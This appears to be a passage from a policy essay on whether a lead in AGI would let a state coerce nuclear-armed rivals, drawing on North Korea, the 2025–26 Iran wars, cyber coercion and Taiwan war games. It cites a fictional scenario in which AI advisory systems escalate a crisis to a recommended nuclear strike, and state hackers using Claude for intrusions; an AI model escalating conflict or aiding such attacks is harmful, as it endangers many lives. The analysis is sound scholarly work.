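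In June 1994 President Clinton considered bombing Yongbyon. His commander in Korea warned that a war could kill as many as a million people, and Clinton accepted a negotiated freeze instead. Much of the danger came from artillery, since Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border. A 2020 RAND study counted nearly 6,000 North Korean guns and rocket launchers within range of South Korean population centres and estimated that an hour of fire could kill or wound more than 200,000 people.

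China's protection is older still. When American troops approached the Chinese border in 1950, China sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to drive them back. Its 1961 treaty with North Korea is still in force. Beijing has voted for sanctions but has never let them go far enough to bring down the government, because it does not want refugees or American troops on its border.

Artillery and China can therefore explain much of North Korea's safety, and all of it before 2006. Nuclear weapons have added a threat to Japan and the American mainland, which the artillery can't reach. They also give North Korea a backup if either of the older protections fails. This could matter a great deal against an AGI leader, which might use better sensors and faster targeting to destroy the guns before they did much damage. China might also decide that defending North Korea was not worth a war.

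For most of the time since 2006, North Korea's arsenal was too small and too exposed to guarantee retaliation against the United States. So its survival under pressure is a little like China's in 1969, when Chinese retaliation was also doubtful.

### The attacks on Iran

Sanctions had worked better on Iran. In 2015 it agreed to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to limit enrichment for years. Lonergan and Poznansky attribute the agreement to Iran's wish for sanctions relief, but stress that it took years and the cooperation of many countries. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and the American sanctions that followed did little to slow enrichment. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

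Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and air defences and killing senior commanders and scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, dropping its largest bunker-busting bombs, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The Iranian government counted more than 1,000 dead. The bombing wrecked much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was.

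The second war began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI targeting system, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Even that pace would be too slow for Korea. At 1,000 targets a day, destroying nearly 6,000 artillery pieces would take most of a week, while RAND's casualty estimate covers a single hour.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is still disputed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's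 chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

The opening strikes killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who had ruled Iran since 1989. This was the kind of attack on a government's leaders that Aschenbrenner expects AGI to make easy, but within about ten days Iran's clerics had chosen Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. It also nearly stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. When a ceasefire took effect in April, the Islamic Republic was still in power and had not handed over its enriched uranium.

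Overwhelming air power and AI-assisted targeting did not make Iran surrender quickly, even though it had no nuclear weapons. But they let the United States and Israel kill Iran's ruler and bomb the country for weeks, which nobody has tried against North Korea since its first nuclear test. A 2022 North Korean law requires an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. Nobody knows whether the armed forces would obey, but an attacker would have to consider that they might.

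### Too many differences for two cases

The comparison suggests that nuclear weapons kept North Korea safe and that Iran suffered for not having them. But the two countries also differed in the non-nuclear protections that had helped keep North Korea safe before 2006.

For years Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supplied, gave Iran an equivalent of North Korea's artillery near Seoul, because it could fire thousands of rockets at Israeli cities. Israel crippled Hezbollah in the autumn of 2024 and damaged Iran's air defences that October, and Iran's ally in Syria, Bashar al-Assad, fell in December. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons throughout this period, so its lack of them can't explain why the attack came in 2025 and not in 2015. The growth of its uranium stockpile might explain the timing, and so might the change of president in Washington.

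Iran also had no great power committed to fight for it. Its treaty with Russia, signed in January 2025, has no mutual defence clause, while North Korea's treaty with Russia has one. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference in the countries' treatment came from nuclear weapons and how much from artillery or allies.

Iran's nuclear programme did not produce a weapon in time to deter an attack, and it was one of the main reasons for attacking. A state is in most danger when its rivals think it is about to get a bomb. North Korea passed through this period with its artillery and its Chinese alliance intact, whereas Iran had lost most of its conventional protection.

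Nuclear weapons seem to protect a government from conquest more reliably than they protect its territory from air strikes. American-led forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, and NATO air power helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Neither had nuclear weapons. Pakistan does, but India still bombed it in 2019 and 2025.

North Korean state media have cited Iraq and Libya as proof that a government should never give up its nuclear weapons. Leah and Lowther (2017), in *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace*, argue that North Korea built its weapons to counter American conventional superiority and paid little attention to the shrinking American nuclear arsenal. The timing is consistent with this, since the United States and Russia had cut their nuclear stockpiles by about 90 per cent. However, Leah and Lowther do not test their explanation against others, such as prestige.

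They also quote Saddam, who wanted an Arab bomb to deter Israel from using its own, so that "the conventional armies" could fight without either side using nuclear weapons. His plan for war relied on Snyder's paradox. If an AGI lead makes countries without nuclear weapons easier to defeat, more of them may want the bomb, either for safety, as in North Korea, or to make their own attacks possible.

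### Why hacking has rarely compelled governments

The United States reportedly used cyber operations against North Korea too. Reuters reported in 2015 that Washington had tried around 2010 to attack the North's nuclear programme with a relative of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but could not get into the isolated computers that ran the programme. In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korean missile tests in 2014. The Musudan missile then failed in most of its launches. Sabotage, a difficult engine and a rushed test schedule may all have contributed. In 2017 North Korea switched to a different engine and soon had working intercontinental missiles.

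These operations were sabotage, which delays a rival even if it concedes nothing. Coercion requires the rival to know who is attacking and what would make the attacks stop. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace* reports that less than 5 per cent of coercive cyber operations have achieved their aims and counts Stuxnet among the failures. Judging Stuxnet as coercion seems unfair, because its makers kept it secret and attached no demand to it. A count of concessions can miss sabotage that succeeded in delaying a rival.

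*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) examines whether a state can compel another by cyber means alone. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan thought hackers could do more by wearing down a rival's systems, blocking its military plans or disrupting its leadership than by intimidating or punishing its population. A victim can also use a specific threat to work out what to repair. Erica Lonergan (formerly Borghard) and Poznansky add that most cyber damage is slight and reversible. A government that relies on hacking may also reveal that it is unwilling to make greater sacrifices.

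The effect of a threat also depends on what the target values. Threatening banks puts little pressure on a government that cares more about controlling information, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. During the war of June 2025, a hacking group that press reports link to Israel disrupted Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah and destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency. Iran was being bombed at the same time, and nothing suggests that the hacking changed its decisions.

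Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* offers a more general explanation. Hackers work by secretly taking over someone else's system, so discovery usually ends the operation. They want speed, intense effects and control over those effects, but improving one tends to make the others worse. A fast operation leaves less time to study the target, so hackers make more mistakes. A larger one touches more computers, which makes discovery more likely. Stuxnet took about five years to develop and was carefully controlled, but it still spread far beyond its target, and a Belarusian security firm then found it.

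Maschmeyer tested the theory on Russian operations against Ukraine, where conditions should have favored Russia. Its hackers were among the world's best, many Ukrainian factories used Russian technology, and Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions.

| Operation | Time taken | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disrupted some of its computers | Within 20 hours |
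| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut off electricity | Within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Less disruption than intended | Within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on a very large scale | Much of the data permanently lost |

Maschmeyer judges that the first three had negligible strategic value. NotPetya did far more damage, but the hackers lost control of it and it spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Russian missiles and drones have caused repeated blackouts across Ukraine since 2022, but even these have not made Kyiv surrender.

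### Which limits AI could loosen

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that attackers have struggled with a shortage of experts, the difficulty of predicting their operations' effects, and complicated secrecy rules, and that AI agents will help most with the shortage. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in during British government tests took under six hours, and an AGI leader could run thousands of such agents at once.

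Faster preparation could also make temporary damage matter more. Russia spent 19 months preparing a blackout that lasted about six hours. If AI cut the preparation to a week and repairs still took six hours, the power would be off less than 4 per cent of the time. To keep it off half the time, the attacker would need a new way in every 12 hours. Hackers have never come close to that pace against a national grid, but an AGI leader might, at least until the laggard went back to manual controls.

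The need for secrecy would weaken cyber threats less if AI found enough flaws in a rival's systems. A state loses a route into a rival's grid by proving that it exists, but if it had a thousand, it could reveal one by cutting power to a small town for an hour, then threaten to use the rest. The threat would be more believable than any cyber threat so far, though the demonstration would also prompt the rival to search for the other routes.

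Staying hidden may remain difficult for cyber attackers. Maschmeyer (2026) argues in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because current models are good at detecting patterns and poor at deception. For example, a Chinese state-backed group used Claude for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, but got into only a few, mostly with publicly available tools that well-equipped defenders can recognise. Another group used AI to steal 150 gigabytes from the Mexican government, but human hackers had taken more than 15 times as much from it a month earlier.

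The Astra models' break-ins came after Maschmeyer's April 2026 article and already make its claim that models struggle to create original attacks look dated. Its claim about deception has held up better, since GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor at evading detection in Irregular's tests.

The theory also assumes that both sides automate, and Maschmeyer accepts that a side without AI would be at a disadvantage. It therefore applies less to a large AGI lead than to a contest between equals. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) says AI may favour attackers, partly because the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run. An AGI leader could pay to run them, but a lagging state under a chip embargo might be unable to.

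Control over an attack's effects is harder to improve. An attacker has to know how a rival's power stations, hospitals and military bases depend on one another, and much of that information is secret or was never written down. AI could build better simulations, but they would still rely on guesses about whatever it could not observe. An AGI leader trying to stay below the nuclear threshold would need this control more than speed, because a blackout that accidentally cut off a missile base could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

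AI would do least to solve the problem of reassurance. A laggard that gives in needs to know that the attacks will stop, but spying on a network takes much the same software as attacking it. If the laggard later finds an intruder, it may conclude that a new campaign of coercion has begun, even if the leader is only spying. The better the leader's AI became at hiding, the harder it would be for the laggard to confirm that the leader had left, and the less the laggard would gain by giving in.

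## A war over Taiwan: when conventional strikes endanger nuclear forces

The United States and China last fought each other in Korea, before China had nuclear weapons. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. To defeat an invasion, the United States might want to destroy missiles, submarines, radars and command posts that China also needs for nuclear retaliation. India and Pakistan largely avoided this problem in 2025. India hit air bases and radars but spared Pakistan's nuclear installations, as the two governments had agreed in 1988. The United States and China have no such agreement.

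A lead in AGI would presumably make American conventional strikes more thorough. But China's restraint would depend partly on its leaders believing that their arsenal was safe and that their government could survive losing the war. A very effective conventional campaign could weaken both beliefs, even if Washington did not want it to.

### Inadvertent escalation and entanglement

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen examined how a conventional war could turn nuclear without either government planning it. He worried that NATO aircraft bombing Soviet air defences, or NATO navies hunting submarines in northern waters, might persuade Soviet leaders that they were losing their ability to retaliate. Unlike brinkmanship, inadvertent escalation comes from operations that commanders consider ordinary, and they may not notice the danger.

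Entanglement makes such mistakes easier to make. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways it could lead to nuclear war. The first is crisis instability, in which a state comes to fear for its nuclear forces and hurries to protect or use them. The second is misinterpreted warning, in which a state might attack its enemy's early-warning or communications systems only to win the conventional war, and the enemy might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. The third is what Acton calls the damage-limitation window. The United States plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before they are launched. If it feared losing the sensors it needs for this, it might act while it still could.

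Acton later added a preface because readers might think he meant that the United States could disarm China or Russia. He believes it could not, but he thinks political leaders might not understand how badly an attempt would fail. These dangers can therefore arise even when both sides have secure retaliatory forces, because a government may act on a mistaken belief about its own forces or its rival's.

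### Missiles, submarines and radars with two jobs

The DF-26 is a Chinese ballistic missile fired from a truck, with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach the American bases on Guam. In its 2024 report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon counted about 250 launchers for missiles in this range class. According to *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018), the DF-26 reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China would probably fire conventionally armed DF-26s at airfields and ships, so American commanders would want to destroy the launchers early.

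Suppose an American missile destroyed a DF-26 launcher on a road in southern China. The Americans could not tell whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear. If it was nuclear, Beijing would have lost part of its deterrent and would have to guess whether the Americans had made a mistake or begun to disarm China. It might move its other nuclear missiles out of their bases to hide them. The United States would then detect nuclear launchers dispersing by satellite in the middle of a war, and Washington could mistake this for preparation to fire.

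China could reduce the risk by keeping its nuclear and conventional missiles apart. Acton and colleagues think it may not want to, because uncertainty about which missiles carry nuclear warheads could deter the United States from attacking any of them.

Submarines pose a similar problem. American forces would hunt the Chinese attack submarines that threatened their ships. China also has six Jin-class submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and Beijing might be unable to tell which type the Americans were hunting. If a missile submarine stopped answering, Beijing might not know whether the Americans had sunk it, let alone whether they had meant to. Acton and colleagues expect uncrewed underwater vehicles to make this worse, since a navy can use them more aggressively when no crew is at risk. An AGI leader would probably have many of them.

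Some Chinese missile bases oversee both nuclear and conventional brigades. A strike meant to disable the conventional missiles could therefore cut nuclear units off from Beijing. Hackers might enter the bases' communications network only to read messages, but the Chinese could mistake their code for a weapon. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complexity and entanglement make inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely.

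The United States has the same weakness. Its early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attack and also help its defences intercept conventional missiles. China might attack them to help its conventional missiles reach American bases, and Washington might expect nuclear missiles to follow. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on its warning and command systems. If China led in AGI and could easily blind those satellites, this would be the greater worry.

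### China's growing arsenal

Beijing's fear at losing some of its nuclear weapons would depend on how many it had left. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, with slower growth than before, but still expected it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI estimated at least 600 in January 2025. China has built three large fields of missile silos in its interior, and the Pentagon thinks more than 100 of the silos have been loaded. China also has long-range missiles on trucks, which are harder to find, and some missiles on bombers.

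In peacetime, China is thought to keep most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. Cancian (2024), in *Confronting Armageddon*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that getting a much larger arsenal ready would take about a month and be impossible to hide. The Pentagon thinks China is developing the ability to launch some missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Between 2017 and 2021, China deployed new radars and seven infrared satellites that could support this. Launching on warning would make China's silo-based missiles harder to destroy in a first strike, but it would make China more dependent on radars that an American commander might want to destroy as part of the conventional war.

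### Would China use nuclear weapons first?

China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In "Would China Go Nuclear?" (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued that it might do so anyway in a war with the United States. An American conventional campaign would threaten much of China's nuclear arsenal. Talmadge was more concerned that Beijing, seeing the losses, could reasonably fear that the Americans were trying to disarm it with conventional weapons or preparing a nuclear strike. It might then use a few nuclear weapons to gain a military advantage or to frighten Washington into stopping.

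Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel reached a more reassuring view of Chinese intentions in "Dangerous Confidence?" (2019), after studying Chinese military writings and interviewing Chinese specialists. The specialists doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, which gave China's leaders a reason to avoid even limited nuclear use. China had no tactical nuclear weapons, and its nuclear doctrine contained plans only for retaliation. The specialists were also confident that a war with the United States would stay non-nuclear.

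These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Talmadge asks what Beijing might do while it was losing missiles, whereas Cunningham and Fravel describe what Chinese experts believe in peacetime. Cunningham and Fravel consider this confidence dangerous in itself, because a government that does not expect inadvertent escalation may not see it coming. Acton and colleagues add that such a government would also be more likely to assume the worst about ambiguous events during a war.

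Both arguments are now dated. China had fewer than 300 warheads when Talmadge wrote, so losing a few dozen would have mattered more than it would today. But the Pentagon now thinks China probably wants lower-yield warheads, which would give it options for limited use that it lacked in 2019.

### Fifteen invasions of Taiwan

CSIS tested some of these fears in 2024 with a war game about a Chinese invasion set in 2028. It ran the game 15 times with 85 players from backgrounds in the armed forces, government and universities. They commanded the American, Japanese and Chinese forces, and rules based on operations research decided the battles. The designers varied whether the Americans could attack the Chinese mainland and, if so, whether they could hit targets with a nuclear role. They also varied whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons. Players could only recommend nuclear use to their political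 leaders. The organisers had secretly decided to approve every request so they could see as many kinds of escalation as possible.

The results give little support to the fear of inadvertent escalation. American players sank Chinese missile submarines in two games and hit shared command posts in two others. In one of the latter, they also destroyed nuclear warheads while attacking conventional missiles. No China team seriously considered a nuclear response, because each thought it could still retaliate if it had to. One American team deliberately used conventional weapons to attack every Chinese nuclear platform within reach and also struck at China's leaders, but the China team still reacted calmly.

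The China teams turned to nuclear weapons when they were losing the invasion. Their landing fleets suffered steady losses, and between the third and fifth weeks the troops on Taiwan ran short of supplies. Many players feared that the surrender of tens of thousands of soldiers could endanger Communist Party rule. Twelve games reached a crisis of this kind, and in seven of them the China team chose nuclear weapons, usually against Taiwanese troops. The outcome then depended on the American reply:

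| American reply | Games | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Left the war | 2 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attacked cities or targets inside them | 3 | General nuclear war |
| Attacked Chinese troops on Taiwan | 1 | Return to the pre-war situation |

The designers gave the United States about 1,550 nuclear warheads to China's 840, but this advantage did not affect the China teams' decisions. Five of the 15 games ended with a ceasefire under which China withdrew its troops and got its prisoners back. These terms would let Beijing claim it had only meant to punish the island.

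The side that was winning could also misjudge its position. The United States and Japan typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week. One American team wrongly concluded it was heading for defeat and fired more than a thousand nuclear warheads at China's nuclear forces. Enough Chinese missiles survived to kill several million Americans, and Washington let China keep part of Taiwan.

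The CSIS games suggest that an AGI leader should worry more about defeating China too completely than about hitting a nuclear missile by mistake. If technology let it defeat China in days instead of weeks, Beijing would have to decide sooner whether to use nuclear weapons, with less time to negotiate a way out. But the AGI leader might also be able to sink the invasion fleet before it landed, which would leave few soldiers stranded on Taiwan and make the defeat easier for Beijing to disguise.

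In another war game, run by CNAS (2023), the China team used a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam in response to American attacks on the mainland. No China team in the CSIS games considered doing so for that reason.

### Hacking a rival's nuclear command system

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested a narrower question with many more players, 580 people in 115 teams. Each team governed an invented country with a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength. In the first scenario the neighbour stirred up a revolt and took over a border region, and in the second it invaded. The researchers randomly gave some teams a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably stop it from launching. They told some teams that the neighbour could do the same to them.

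| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A way to hack the rival | 41% | 21% |
| A way to hack the rival, and a weakness of its own | 38% | 11% |
| Only a weakness of its own | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Fear of being hacked did not lead to nuclear first strikes, although many theorists expect it to. Many vulnerable teams became more cautious because they doubted their own weapons would work. Being able to hack the rival was more dangerous, because it made teams overconfident and encouraged them to attack its nuclear forces. Among teams that could hack the rival and had no weakness of their own, 45 per cent used the hack in the first scenario and 82 per cent in the second.

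The 21 per cent who used nuclear weapons were only about six teams, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between teams that could hack the rival and teams that could not.

An AGI leader would be in much the same position as the teams in the first row. The researchers told those teams that the hack would probably work, and deliberately made it more powerful than a real one is likely to be. If a leader believed a similar briefing about a laggard with a secure arsenal, it would be wrong, and might find out only after it had attacked.

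Some vulnerable teams protected themselves by automating nuclear launches or letting junior commanders order them. One team told its commanders to retaliate even if an attack on the command system succeeded. If a laggard had given such orders, a leader that hacked the laggard's network to prevent a nuclear launch could cause one.

### The Heritage simulation

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research organisation, used an AI model instead of human players to simulate a war over Taiwan in 2030. In Keay and Peters (2026), *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both sides of the war 100 times under each of four sets of assumptions. Its instructions contained Keay and Peters's theory of escalation and material from an exercise with 15 human players. The organisers had designed that exercise to introduce nuclear escalation after three weeks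 of fighting, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*.

In the basic version, which assumed that the United States was short of precision weapons, China won 32 per cent of the wars and the United States 21 per cent. Only 2 per cent ended in catastrophic escalation. When the United States had more short- and medium-range nuclear weapons in the region, it won 35 per cent and China 19 per cent. When the United States used nuclear weapons early, it won about a quarter of the wars, and an all-out nuclear exchange followed in 13.7 per cent.

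Keay and Peters conclude that the United States should buy more of these weapons and consider using them first against an invasion force. Heritage had already called for a larger arsenal in 2024. The simulation only weakly supports this policy. China used nuclear weapons first in about 15 per cent of the basic runs and 10 per cent of those with the larger American arsenal, a difference that could be chance. More runs would settle whether it is, but they would only measure how one model behaves when given this theory and these assumptions.

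Matthew Cancian, who helped design the CSIS games, uses them to argue for the opposite policy in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He warns that a larger arsenal would take money from conventional forces and make an American first strike more tempting. The CSIS games are better evidence than the simulation because people made the decisions and their choices surprised the designers. But the games tested only one scenario, and more nuclear weapons might still be useful in another.

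### What the games cannot show

None of these exercises can show how likely a nuclear war would be. The CSIS organisers approved requests that a president or a Chinese leader might have refused. Only about a quarter of the people playing China were experts on the country, and they disagreed about whether its leaders would use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Some thought the Communist Party was secure enough to accept a ceasefire and try again later. The games also had no separate team for Taiwan, whose government might surrender, especially after a nuclear attack.

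The most important limit on applying the CSIS games to the AGI question is that China's nuclear losses in them were modest. The China teams could count their losses and see that enough of their nuclear forces remained. Cancian acknowledges that larger losses might have changed the result.

### Faster targeting and less time to think

American forces using AI struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a single day. An AGI leader might hit several times as many in China, including the communications that missile units use to report their losses. Beijing might then be unable to count its remaining weapons, even if most were intact. The China teams stayed calm because they could make that count, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how Beijing would react to such a campaign.

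The attacked government would also have less time to judge what the attacks meant. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, uses two fictional scenarios to argue that there is no firm limit on how far conflict between nuclear-armed states can escalate. In the first, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese sea drone at 6.30 one morning in 2030. Each side's AI advisory system treats the other side's precautions as signs of an attack, and by 7.55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. Human leaders approve each step without time to check the advice.

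The second scenario relies on entanglement. Chinese drones cripple an American aircraft carrier, and an American bomber retaliates against the naval base on Hainan that houses China's missile submarines. Beijing believes the United States is trying to destroy its sea-based nuclear deterrent. It attacks American bases and sets off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere near Hawaii to disable electronics and warn the United States.

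Johnson presents the scenarios as support for the view that any low-level fighting carries some nuclear risk. They make that view easier to picture, but they can't be evidence for it, because Johnson decided how they would end. AI also matters less in the second scenario than in the first, because the mistake is choosing to bomb a nuclear submarine base, which a government could do without AI.

*Algorithmic Stability* reports that in crisis games CSIS held in 2023, how much AI a rival used had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This is some evidence that AI does not by itself make governments more aggressive. But the players were experienced officials thinking about a rival's AI, and a war in which AI determined the speed of the fighting would be a much harder test of that conclusion.

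### Sparing nuclear forces

Better AI could also help an AGI leader avoid nuclear targets. *Threading the Needle* recommends that the United States prepare in peacetime for operations that avoid them, for example by planning not to attack certain dual-use weapons. An AGI leader might follow trucks from a warhead depot and leave alone any launcher they visited. It might learn to tell a missile submarine from an attack submarine by its sound. It could pass up some targets because it would have other ways to win.

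To spare China's nuclear launchers, the United States would need to know which ones they were, and that knowledge is nearly enough to destroy them. If Beijing noticed that its conventional launchers were being destroyed while nuclear ones parked nearby were untouched, it might be reassured about American aims, but it would also learn that the Americans could see the missiles it was trying to hide. It might then scatter those missiles or let their crews fire without orders from Beijing. Leaving whole regions or types of missile alone could be safer for the United States, even if many conventional weapons survived as a result.

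A leader with better targeting might also take greater risks. Johnson quotes Jervis's remark that better brakes would not make a game of Chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster. Commanders who trusted their AI to avoid hitting nuclear weapons might approve attacks they would once have ruled out, such as a strike on a base that holds both nuclear and conventional missiles.

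## Whether a state losing the AGI race would accept decline or escalate

China might also attack Taiwan because it expected to be weaker later. Any state that is behind in the race could reason this way. Even if nobody was attacking it and its arsenal was safe, each year of peace might leave it in a weaker position, which would be a reason to act early.

### Promises the leader cannot make binding

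An AGI leader and a nuclear-armed laggard would both normally prefer a bargain to a war. James Fearon, who later wrote the RAND chapter doubting AGI dominance, explained in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) why such states might still fight. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. Because of this commitment problem, a declining state that expects the balance to worsen may take preventive action, using force or sabotage now.

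Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power are the most dangerous. In an invented example, a leader and a laggard share revenue worth 1 unit a year for ten years. By fighting now, the laggard could secure 0.5 units a year, or 5 in all. If it waits a year, it will be so much weaker that it can secure only 0.1 a year. The leader can offer it all of the first year's revenue, but the laggard will not believe a promise of more than 0.1 a year after that. Peace is then worth at most 1.9 units to the laggard, so it fights. If waiting a year reduced its share only to 0.45, peace would be worth at least 5.05, and the two could make a deal.

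An AGI lead might shift power quickly. But a secure arsenal on each side makes fighting less attractive, because the war might turn nuclear. The laggard's arsenal also limits what the leader can take later. If it always protected 0.45 units a year, the laggard could safely wait, however far it fell behind in other ways. The commitment problem is therefore worst over things the arsenal doesn't protect, such as allies and disputed islands. It is also severe if the laggard suspects that AI will eventually make its arsenal vulnerable.

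### How much nuclear risk a laggard might run

The following numbers are also purely illustrative. A laggard has a prize worth 1, such as its position in its region, and expects to lose 0.4 of that through decline. It is considering a risky step with an even chance of stopping the leader, so the step's expected benefit is half of 0.4, or 0.2. A nuclear war would add 50 to its other losses, so each percentage point of nuclear risk adds an expected loss of 0.5. The step is therefore worthwhile only if the nuclear risk is below 0.4 per cent.

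Now suppose the military balance is the same, but the laggard's rulers fear that decline will bring down their regime, and they value that loss at 25. An even chance of preventing it is worth 12.5, so they would accept a nuclear risk of up to 25 per cent.

| Value of the loss | Chance of stopping the leader | Highest nuclear risk worth running |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0.08% |
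| 25 | 50% | 25% |
| 25 | 10% | 5% |

Threats of ordinary punishment would work mainly on the first kind of government. If the leading state were certain to respond with sanctions that imposed a loss of 0.1 on the laggard, the 0.4 per cent limit would halve, while the 25 per cent limit would hardly change. The larger loss may also fall more on the rulers than on the country. Rulers who expect prison or death if they lose power might take a risk that most of their citizens would reject.

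### What declining powers have done

Great powers have usually retrenched, or cut their commitments, when they declined. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) compared eighteen cases of acute relative decline since 1870 and found that between eleven and fifteen of the powers retrenched (61 to 83 per cent), according to a passage quoted by the Cato Institute. MacDonald and Parent's later book covers sixteen cases and, according to Defense One (2018), finds that most states retrenched promptly and in proportion to their decline because they did not want to go bankrupt and lose their independence.

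MacDonald and Parent also found that the rate of decline could explain how far and in what form states retrenched. This is mildly encouraging for the AGI case, because it suggests that governments notice decline and adjust to it. But they measure decline as a fall in a power's ranking by share of world production, according to a Belfer Center policy brief. Losing a place in that ranking is a much smaller shock than facing a rival whose economy grows by 30 per cent a year. Retrenchment also doesn't rule out violence, since a state can abandon one commitment and fight for another.

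By contrast, Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that major wars typically begin when a militarily powerful state expects a deep and lasting decline. A leading example is Germany in 1914, whose generals feared that Russia's growing army and railways would make Russia unbeatable within a few years. Historians still dispute how much this fear explains Germany's decision to go to war.

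The two studies conflict less than they appear to. MacDonald and Parent selected declining states and examined how those states responded, whereas Copeland selected mostly major wars and crises and examined their causes. Preventive motives could cause many major wars even if few declining states start one. Copeland's theory also implies that a state falling behind would be most dangerous early, while it was still strong enough to have some hope of winning.

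Japan attacked the United States in 1941 despite having a far smaller economy. That summer Washington had frozen Japanese assets and cut off the oil Japan's navy depended on, and it wanted Japan to withdraw from China. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. Few of Japan's leaders thought they could defeat the United States outright. They hoped to seize South-East Asia's oil and make the war so long and bloody that Washington would settle.

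In a chapter for the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller cites Japan as a state that strategic desperation drove into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the AGI race might feel similarly desperate. An American chip embargo combined with a demand for territory would come uncomfortably close to the position Japan was in. But Japan had no nuclear weapons to protect its home islands if it waited, and the United States did not yet have any to punish an attack. A nuclear-armed state losing the race would therefore be safer giving way than Japan was, and would risk far more by fighting.

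The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson, quoted in The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019), argues that rising states are less predatory towards declining ones that can do them significant harm. If so, a secure nuclear arsenal makes retreat safer, a protection that few of the powers in MacDonald and Parent's study had. The Soviet Union had such an arsenal when it gave up Eastern Europe.

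### Gambling to avoid a loss

Prospect theory suggests that a laggard might take risks that the calculations above don't justify. In one of the experiments behind the theory, published in 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and taking an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had the larger expected loss, 3,200, but 92 per cent chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80 per cent preferred the certain 3,000. A government that regards decline as a certain loss may likewise prefer a bad gamble that offers some hope of avoiding it.

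In the same paper, however, 83 per cent of people chose to lose 5 pounds for certain rather than take a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. People tend to give very small probabilities too much weight, which is one reason they buy insurance. A slight risk of nuclear war looks more like this choice than the earlier one. Prospect theory therefore predicts that the laggard will be reckless if it sees a large chance of an ordinary defeat, but cautious if it sees a small chance of catastrophe.

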